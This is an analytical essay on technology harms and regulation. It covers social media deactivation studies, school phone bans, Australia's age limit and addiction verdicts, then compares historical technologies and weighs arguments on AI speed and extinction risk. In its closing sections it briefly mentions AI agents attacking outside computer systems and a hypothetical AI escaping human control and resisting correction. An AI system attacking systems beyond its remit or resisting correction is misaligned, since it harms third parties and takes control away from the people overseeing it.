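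Companies can profit from making it unpleasant not to use their products. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple, whose iPhones show messages from Android phones in green bubbles, so that everyone in a conversation can see who lacks an iPhone. The 2023 version of their paper also reports a survey in which 91% of iPhone owners preferred that Apple release a new model every other year rather than every year, although the question did not mention any drawbacks.

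### How far to trust the experiment

Students who refused to take part probably valued the platforms more than those who agreed. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to join the deactivation study. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% told the researchers they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, compared with 57% of those who were willing. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47% of all Instagram users, which is not a majority but is still a remarkable share for a popular product.

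The TikTok result also depends on which question users were asked. While 60% would pay to switch off TikTok on their campus for four weeks, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Some of the 60% may have wanted only a temporary break. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a large minority of users are trapped than that most are.

Students may also have doubted that the mass deactivation would happen. The researchers said they would carry it out only if they recruited more than two-thirds of the students at a university, but the recruitment company's panel covered, on average, 7% of undergraduates at the colleges in the sample. Participants still put the chance of the Instagram deactivation at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more for it. Disbelief therefore probably did not produce the result, though it could have affected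 the exact amounts.

Students may instead have been expressing a general dislike of technology companies or of other people staring at their phones. To check this, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, which people rarely use just because they fear missing out. Students wanted to keep the apps even when the choice applied to everyone, and only 5% preferred a world without them.

The experiment included no children, although most of the new restrictions are meant for them. A 14-year-old may feel more pressure to join than a college student, or may enjoy the apps more.

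### Wishing a product had never been invented

A poll of a broader group found similar regret. In 2024 Haidt and the Harris Poll asked 1,006 Americans aged 18 to 27 whether they wished that each of several products "was never invented". In the results quoted by Willison (2025), half said yes for X, formerly Twitter, 47% for TikTok, 43% for Snapchat, 37% for Facebook and 34% for Instagram. Fewer than 20% said yes for YouTube, Netflix or the internet itself. Haidt and a co-author argued in The Salt Lake Tribune (2024) that young people do not much regret being able to send messages, watch films and look things up, and that there would be far less resentment if phones did only that.

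The people who wished TikTok had never been invented included some who did not use it and would lose nothing without it. The Express Tribune's *Gen Z surprisingly wish TikTok was never invented* (2024) also reports that 52% of respondents said social media had benefited their lives and 29% that it had harmed them. Someone can benefit from one platform and wish that another did not exist, or enjoy all of them and still think the world would be better without them.

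Tubefilter (2026) reports a newer Harris Poll in which only a quarter of respondents from this generation wished TikTok had never existed. Regret may have faded, but the share of people holding an opinion rarely halves in a year and a half, and a change in the question or the sample could explain much of the difference.

### School phone bans

When a school locks up every phone, it removes part of the pressure to stay online, because no pupil has to be the only one offline. At least 40 American states have banned or restricted phones during the school day since 2023, according to *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains* (Barshay, 2026). These restrictions began about a decade after smartphones became common among teenagers.

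The most detailed study of the results is Allcott, Baron and colleagues' *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (2026). It compares changes at schools where pupils put their phones in magnetically locked pouches each morning with changes at similar schools that did not buy pouches. The pouches clearly reduced phone use. Teachers said the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13%, and location signals from phones on school grounds fell by about 30% by the third year.

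Test scores hardly changed. The three main American studies report them in different units, so the last column shows how far each result would move a student who starts at the median.

| Study | Rule | Effect on test scores | New percentile of a student at the 50th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida district, October 2025 | Phones silent and out of sight | +0.6 percentile points | 50.6 |
| Allcott and colleagues, May 2026 | Locked pouches | Near zero, and at most about 0.008 SD | 50.3 at most |
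| Harvard, November 2026 | Locked pouches | +0.0087 SD | 50.3 |

The Harvard researchers described their result much more hopefully. They studied 3.3 million students and estimated that the pouches added one to two weeks of learning a year, according to ABC News' *Do school phone bans help students learn?* (2026). The two descriptions are compatible because students of the same age differ so widely that a year of learning is only a fraction of a standard deviation (SD). If 0.0087 SD is one to two weeks of learning, a 36-week school year is about 0.16 to 0.31 SD.

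Thomas Kane, who led the Harvard study, told Barshay that pouches are good value because they cost about $25 each, while tutoring costs thousands of dollars per student. He also expects the gains to add up over several years. Thomas Dee, one of Allcott's co-authors, called the early results "largely disappointing" and would not assume that such small gains would add up. Kane is right that a very cheap measure can be worthwhile even if it achieves little. But Allcott and colleagues followed schools for up to three years after they adopted pouches and found that the average effects stayed close to zero.

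In the first year, pupils at schools with pouches reported well-being 0.2 SD lower, and suspensions rose by about 16%. By the second year after adoption, well-being was 0.16 SD higher than it would otherwise have been, and the rise in disciplinary problems had faded. A one-year study would have missed this reversal. The later gain is less certain because only early adopters had used pouches for that long, and those schools may differ from the rest. Allcott and colleagues found no measurable reduction in online bullying, and attendance improved by less than a tenth of a percentage point, if at all.

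Other studies found clearer gains in grades or attendance. In the Florida district, attendance and test scores improved in the second year. Bans in Norwegian middle schools raised girls' grades and reduced bullying and visits for mental health care. Researchers also found better scores after bans in England, Spain and Rio de Janeiro, but no academic effect in Sweden. In the only randomised trial, conducted with college students in India, collecting phones in class notably improved weaker students' grades, according to The Hechinger Report. Allcott and colleagues add that overall well-being in that trial did not change significantly.

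These studies don't measure the full effect of having no phone. Most schools that bought pouches already had some rule about phones, so the studies compare a strict rule with a lenient one. Pupils could still get distracted on school laptops, and they got their phones back in the afternoon. Some never gave them up, and ABC News reports that teenagers have put old phones, and even phone-shaped rocks, into their pouches. A disappointing result for school bans is therefore weak evidence that phones are harmless.

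### Australia's age limit

Australia went much further in December 2025, when it became the first country to bar children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. Children face no penalty under the law, but a platform that systematically fails to keep them out can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. In June 2026 the government announced plans to double the maximum fine.

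The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, is following the results in a two-year study of more than 4,000 people. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) gives its first figures:

| Share of under-16s | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Using social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

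The number of account holders had therefore fallen by about a fifth, but the number of users had fallen by only about a twentieth. Many children were already watching without their own account before the law took effect. Some of the fall may be seasonal, since the Australian summer holidays start in December and children were back at school in March. Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports statistically significant reductions on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no sign that children had turned to AI chatbots instead.

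Most under-16s who had accounts before the law either kept them or opened new ones. eSafety blamed the platforms' weak age checks and was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* reports that university researchers found more than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms, some through shared or alternative accounts.

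The companies' own account totals look more impressive, but they are a poor measure of how many children left, because one child can have several accounts and can replace any that are closed. iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* gives Meta's total for the first year.

The government defended the law by comparing it to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Teenagers break that rule too, and few people want to abolish it. Social media differs because, if the American experiment is a guide, a child who obeys while four-fifths of the class stay online may end up worse off than before, like the student who quit TikTok alone. The law could then do some harm to the most obedient children until many more obey. Better age checks might change this. The figures from March came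 too soon to show any effect on mental health.

### Verdicts against the platforms

American courts have considered whether companies design their services to be addictive, which would be another reason, besides pressure from friends, why users do not stop. In one such case, a Los Angeles jury found on 25 March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) quotes a campaigner who said that this verdict and one in New Mexico the day before had ended the companies' "free rein to addict and harm children".

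The award was $6 million. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta has appealed and disputes the jury's finding that the company set out to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

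A jury decides whether a company is liable for one person's injury, so the verdict does not establish how much social media harms teenagers on average. The courts and the public also do not always blame the same platforms. YouTube lost in Los Angeles but was among the least regretted products in Haidt's poll.

Addiction and a collective trap call for different remedies. A person hooked on endless videos could benefit from a less compulsive design even if nobody else's app changed. But a person who stays to keep up with friends needs the friends to leave too, or needs the platform to reduce what people lose by being absent. Bursztyn and colleagues say their results could strengthen the case for taxes or broad restrictions on social media, and especially for regulating features that make people afraid of being left out.

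Litigation has also revealed research that companies had kept private. The clearest example is the 2020 experiment in which people felt better after a week without Facebook. Meta did not follow it up. One small experiment would not have proved that Facebook was harmful, but Meta was much better placed than any outsider to run a larger one. Parents and lawmakers could not ask for it because they did not know about the first. The makers of leaded petrol had a similar advantage when they paid for most of the research on their product.

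### Too late or too early

Haidt and Tristan Harris use this history to argue that AI needs limits before it spreads. The collective trap supports their argument without relying on the disputed mental health figures. Early on, a government could have set an age limit while most children were still offline and few would have lost touch with friends because of it. By 2025, Australia had to get children to leave platforms their friends already used, and most of the children stayed.

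This history can also be read as a warning against acting too soon. Allcott and colleagues note that critics of school bans have pointed to the limited evidence that the bans work. The first of the three main American studies appeared about two years after states began passing restrictions, and it found only small gains. Australia passed a national law without knowing whether it could keep children off the platforms or whether they would be happier as a result. On this reading, lawmakers responded to alarm among parents and to a popular book while researchers were still arguing about the cause of the trouble.

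Both criticisms can be correct, because governments acted after the products had spread widely but before the evidence was strong. Some restrictions do more harm than others if they turn out to be mistaken. A school that regrets buying phone pouches has lost about $25 per pupil and had a difficult first year, but it can give the phones back. An age limit is more serious for a lonely teenager whose only friends are online.

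Governments could have had better evidence much sooner. In 2022, Braghieri and colleagues published evidence that Facebook had harmed students, but the surveys they used dated from 2008 or earlier.

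## How the cases compare and whether they carry over to AI

Good evidence about social media came late, but some earlier harms took far longer to recognise, and others took only days. The table compares the cases on the five questions from the opening section.

| Technology | Benefits and harms against the counterfactual | Who bore the harm | Time before people recognised it | Could people reverse it? | Attempts to slow it |
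|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 154 million deaths prevented in fifty years; about 260 polio cases from Cutter's vaccine | Vaccinated children, their families and contacts | 15 days | The fault, yes; deaths and lasting paralysis, no | A suspension of weeks made the vaccine safer |
| Textile machinery | Much cheaper cloth and, later, higher wages; ruin for hand trades | Spinners, weavers and enslaved cotton growers | None for the workers, who saw it at once | Not within most weavers' working lives | The Luddites failed |
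| Leaded petrol | Slightly better engines; large losses of IQ | Everyone near traffic, above all children | More than 50 years | Lead in blood fell quickly; lost IQ did not return | Sales stopped for a year, then resumed |
| Genetic engineering | New medicines; the feared microbes never appeared | A few patients who waited longer | A few years to learn that the danger was small | Nobody had to find out | A short pause, then rules that loosened |
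| Nuclear power | Far fewer deaths than coal | People near accidents; after closures, people breathing coal smoke | Accidents, at once; deaths from smoke, only through statistics | Partly, over decades | Germany's phase-out probably cost thousands of lives |
| Social media and smartphones | Easier contact; small average harm to adults, uncertain harm to teenagers | Heavy users, especially some girls, and some non-users | About 18 years, with much still in dispute | Adults' mood improves within weeks of stopping | School bans and age limits, with small effects so far |

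### Patterns in the record

How fast people recognised a harm had little to do with its size and more to do with how visible it was. Leaded petrol hurt a whole generation, but its harm was harder to notice than that of Cutter's vaccine, which killed 11 people and left children paralysed, because a child who had lost a few IQ points looked like any other.

Much of the harm fell on people who had not chosen the product. Most of the people who fell ill because of Cutter's vaccine had not received it. Petrol harmed children who lived beside main roads, and power looms harmed weavers, though neither group had bought the product. This helps to explain why markets rarely corrected a harm by themselves, since a company is less likely to lose customers when its product harms other people.

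In most cases, scientists found the harm and governments stopped it. Even General Motors gave up leaded petrol only because of a law on other pollutants. Markets did more for British workers, whose wages eventually rose, though too late for most handloom weavers. Governments were not reliable either. The United States let leaded petrol back on sale in 1926, and Germany closed its reactors before its coal stations.

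These cases cannot be used to estimate the odds that a new technology will do harm. People still argue about them because something went wrong or nearly did, whereas a random sample of inventions would consist mostly of harmless things such as zips and tin openers.

### Reasons to expect AI to turn out well

Alarms about technology have often been wrong, but some were right. The Vicar of Croydon was wrong about printing, and the biologists of 1974 feared microbes that never appeared. The physiologist Yandell Henderson was right about leaded petrol in 1925, as were the weavers who feared for their trade. False alarms did little harm when experiments could disprove them, as the biologists' experiments did, but they did a lot of harm in Germany, where the fear of reactors led to a policy that no test result would have reversed.

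Societies also adapt to new technologies. Britain eventually kept young children out of its mills, and polio vaccine became safer within weeks of the Cutter incident. Gabe and Shimi credit laws, norms and treaties with helping societies cope with new inventions, but they think this now works less well. They argue that technology is arriving faster while institutions have weakened and become rigid, and that destructive uses are easier to find than constructive ones because breaking things is easier than building them. The late response to social media fits their account. Genetic engineering fits it less well, since biologists had containment rules ready within a year of seeing a danger, but that was half a century ago.

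The strongest reason for haste is that people die while they wait. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure disease and ageing. If people now alive have 40 years left on average, and could expect 1,400 years at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, then launching superintelligence raises their life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%:

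(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

The 97% limit depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would make lives very long. If it added only 20 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, but few people who want a slowdown want it to be permanent.

The answer is very different for a delay of one year. About 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay would save more living people than would die because of it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% and that a year of safety work would reduce it to 18% should therefore wait, while someone who thinks the risk is 0.4% should not, because the entire risk is smaller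 than the reduction needed.

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion when he allows for waiting. In his model, launching at once is usually best if the risk is low, but a delay of a few years is often better if the risk is higher. The longest waits are best where safety work makes slow but real progress. He suggests moving quickly to a capable system and then pausing briefly before using it fully, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. His model counts only people alive today. In 2003 he argued that once future generations count, even a very long delay can be right if it lowers the risk of extinction.

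The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, objects in *full speed ahead* that people who hurry AI along are gambling with his chance of reaching 65. He calls the position "abhorrent". Surgery is a good comparison for the odds but a poor one for consent, because a surgeon asks the patient first.

### AI as a "normal" technology

Some researchers think AI will change society slowly enough for people to correct mistakes as they have before. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) added that it does not mean mundane or predictable either.

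Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a better AI method, turning it into a product, and getting people and organisations to adopt it. Each step can only go so fast. A laboratory might train a model that reads X-rays better than any doctor, but a hospital still has to test it, pay for it, retrain its staff and find out who is liable for a mistake. They therefore expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic laws, and that governments should reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from accidents and misuse. If AI is a normal technology, they argue, policies designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse.

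Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have since refined this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check, where it has advanced rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. They still think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how quickly AI affects society. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody finds a better way to run them.

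Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time to shape technology's impacts". They object when the aim becomes preserving the status quo, and their example is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

Their argument is persuasive about effects that depend on wide adoption, such as most job losses. But a change that takes decades can still be too fast for the people whose work it replaces, as it was for the handloom weavers. Slow adoption also doesn't limit harm that starts inside a laboratory, such as the attacks by OpenAI's agents on outside computer systems. And leaded petrol was a normal technology that did its harm slowly, so placing AI in the same class is a reason to look for slow harm as well as to stay calm.

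### What survivors cannot see

Everyone who studies the history of technology belongs to a civilisation that has survived its own inventions. Suppose that 1,000 civilisations each build a machine that has an even chance of destroying its makers. About 500 survive, and historians in all of them can truthfully write that no invention has destroyed their civilisation. Concluding from that record that such machines are safe would be survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted.

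*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) makes the same point about natural disasters that could sterilise a planet. Life has lasted nearly four billion years on Earth, but this is little evidence that such disasters are rare, because observers can only find themselves on planets where life has lasted. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of the Earth's formation, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They concluded that such a disaster strikes a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years.

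That result also makes particle accelerators look safe, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions far more often than physicists do. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that it doesn't provide similar evidence about most human inventions. Advanced AI, for example, has no natural equivalent that has existed for billions of years.

Thomas (2024) disputes that the record is biased, arguing in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that our inability to observe our own extinction does not distort estimates of catastrophic risk the way survivorship bias would. One reason to agree is that people are more likely to survive a safe machine than a deadly one, so surviving is some evidence of safety. Someone might at first think a machine equally likely to be harmless or to have a 50% chance of killing everyone. After surviving it, they could reasonably think it twice as likely to be harmless as dangerous.

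Even an unbiased record would be too short to prove much. If people had made 100 very powerful inventions and none had ended civilisation, there would still be about a 5% chance of that happening with an average risk of 3% each. By the usual statistical standard, the record would therefore rule out only average risks above about 3%, and a 3% chance of ending civilisation is far too high to ignore.

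Near misses are more informative because people survive to report what happened. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. One scholar judged that nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was more likely than not, although other experts think the danger was always very low. If Kennedy was right, treaties and norms only partly explain the eighty years without nuclear war.

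### The urn of inventions

The nuclear estimates appear in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's explanation is that "we have just been lucky", not that people have been careful or wise.

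Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. That difficulty is a fact of physics that nobody knew before doing the research. If bombs had been easy to make, a ban on nuclear physics would have failed as soon as the method leaked, and a tiny minority of people willing to destroy cities could have done so.

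Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and settling conflicts between states. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The remedies he considers, constant surveillance and strong global government, are themselves dangerous, and he acknowledges that surveillance could make tyranny easier.

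The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that luck is hard to prove and that invention is not a blind draw, because engineers build on existing methods in steps they can explain. A car owner may not know which of thousands of parts has failed, but a good mechanic knows how they fit together. Ćirković proposes that researchers map possible technologies in advance, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He admits that critics may think the task too complex, but answers that people have often wrongly declared a technical problem impossible.

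Bostrom himself had conceded part of this. He suggests giving the balls different textures that hint at their colour before people draw. It then makes sense to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. He rejects a halt to all technology as unrealistic and disastrous.

A map of dangerous technologies would be less useful for AI than for most technologies, because people already know roughly where the suspected danger lies and disagree about how large it is. Bengio and LeCun would both put superintelligence on the map, but Bengio might mark it as very dangerous and LeCun as harmless. Companies that expect to make a fortune from a technology may also develop it whatever the map shows. The urn analogy supports slowing AI only if people use the time to examine the next technology or prepare protection against it, because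 delay alone would only postpone a catastrophic one.

### Correction in decades, change in months

AI is changing much faster than people corrected most of the harms in the table. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI led 1% of the company's AI research tasks in March 2026 and 26% by August. He also cites METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If lawmakers took as long to act on AI as they did on phones in schools, they would be regulating models that companies had already replaced many times.

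But correction was sometimes faster. Officials stopped the polio vaccine within weeks, and biologists wrote their rules within months. Both cases involved few makers, a test that could settle the main question, and a government body that could withhold approval or money. Frontier AI also has few makers. It has some useful tests, but none can show that a model is safe the way a laboratory test could show that a batch of vaccine was free of live virus. No American agency yet has the power to stop a training run, though Amodei has asked Congress to create one with that power.

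Some AI harms will be easier to reverse than those of the past. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the company can replace it in an afternoon, whereas lead stays in the soil. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and a system that escaped human control might resist every attempt to correct it. Learning by trial and error has a long record and is a good policy for faulty chatbots. It is riskier for a system that could take control, because people might have no chance to recover from the first serious error.

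### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, used a simple model to work out how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Over 40 years, with continuous compounding, a 1% yearly risk gives:

Income: e^(0.10 × 40) ≈ 55 times its starting level

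Chance of survival: e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 67%, so a 33% chance of extinction

Whether that trade is worth making depends on how people value life against consumption. Jones starts from a typical US estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of losing that year is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption. Growth adds 10%, so using AI is worth the risk at first. As people grow richer, they have more to lose by dying and gain less from consuming more. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the risk then offsets the whole 10% gain.

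How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma):

| What each doubling of income adds to well-being | How long to use the AI | Income multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same every time (γ = 1) | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| Half as much as the previous doubling (γ = 2) | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
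| A quarter as much as the previous doubling (γ = 3) | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |

Small changes in the risk matter just as much. At 2% a year, the cost is 12% of consumption from the start, more than the 10% gain, so people should not use the AI at all under any of the three assumptions. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. The answer also depends on income, because someone very poor gains more from extra income and might sensibly accept a gamble that a rich person would refuse.

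When γ is 2, even infinite income adds little to well-being. On the scale Jones uses, an average American's well-being is 6, and no income could raise it above 7. Ordinary growth would provide part of that gain anyway. Jones calculates that people should accept a one-off extinction risk of only about 7% in return for infinite income.

Longer lives change the result completely. In a second version of the model, everyone faces the risk of extinction once, when AI arrives. If they survive, growth rises from 2% to 10%, and AI may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the largest risk worth taking:

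| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

An extra year of life does not lose value the way an extra car does, and extinction would also take away years of life. Amodei's hope of curing most diseases with AI is therefore a much better argument for accepting the risks of speed than any forecast of economic growth, provided the cures depend on the dangerous kind of AI. If narrower and safer systems could find most of the cures, the first column would be the better guide.

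Jones points out that people in his model treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse because nobody would be left to recover, so they would accept less risk.

The figures in the table are also the highest risks a person would accept to use AI at all, so they do not show how fast to build it. Someone who would accept a 29% risk should still prefer to wait if a short delay could cut the risk to 5%. Jones says it may be best to delay until nobody can reduce the risk any further. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* added pauses to the model. After correcting an error in 2025, Houlden found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

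### Where AI resembles social media

Haidt's comparison with social media works best for chatbots that act as friends or therapists. Companies are again competing for users' time, and people have again adopted the product before anyone could study its lasting effects. No study can yet show how ten years of confiding in a chatbot affects a child. The companies also hold most of the data, as Meta did, but lawmakers could require them to share it with outside researchers while most children are still light users.

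People face less pressure from friends to use chatbots, however. They stay on Instagram largely because their friends are there, but a chatbot is just as useful to someone whose friends have never tried it. An age limit for chatbots might therefore be easier to introduce late, because a child who obeyed it would miss fewer invitations than one who obeyed an age limit for Instagram. People may still feel they have to keep up with classmates or colleagues who use AI.

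The comparison is much weaker for frontier AI. Researchers looked for harm from social media by comparing the average moods of thousands of people, and they had years to argue about the results. That method can't detect a disaster that hasn't happened yet, and there might be no second chance to study one. Medical AI might also help cure diseases such as cancer, so limiting it by mistake might do far more harm than limiting social media by mistake.

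AI developers, by contrast, are in something very like a collective trap, since a company that slows down alone loses ground even if all of them would prefer a slower race. Australia had to get millions of teenagers off social media at once, and most of them did not want to leave. The leading American AI companies are few enough to meet in one room, and the heads of four of them have already said that they want to slow down. The Chinese companies are harder to include, and no parliament can make them join.
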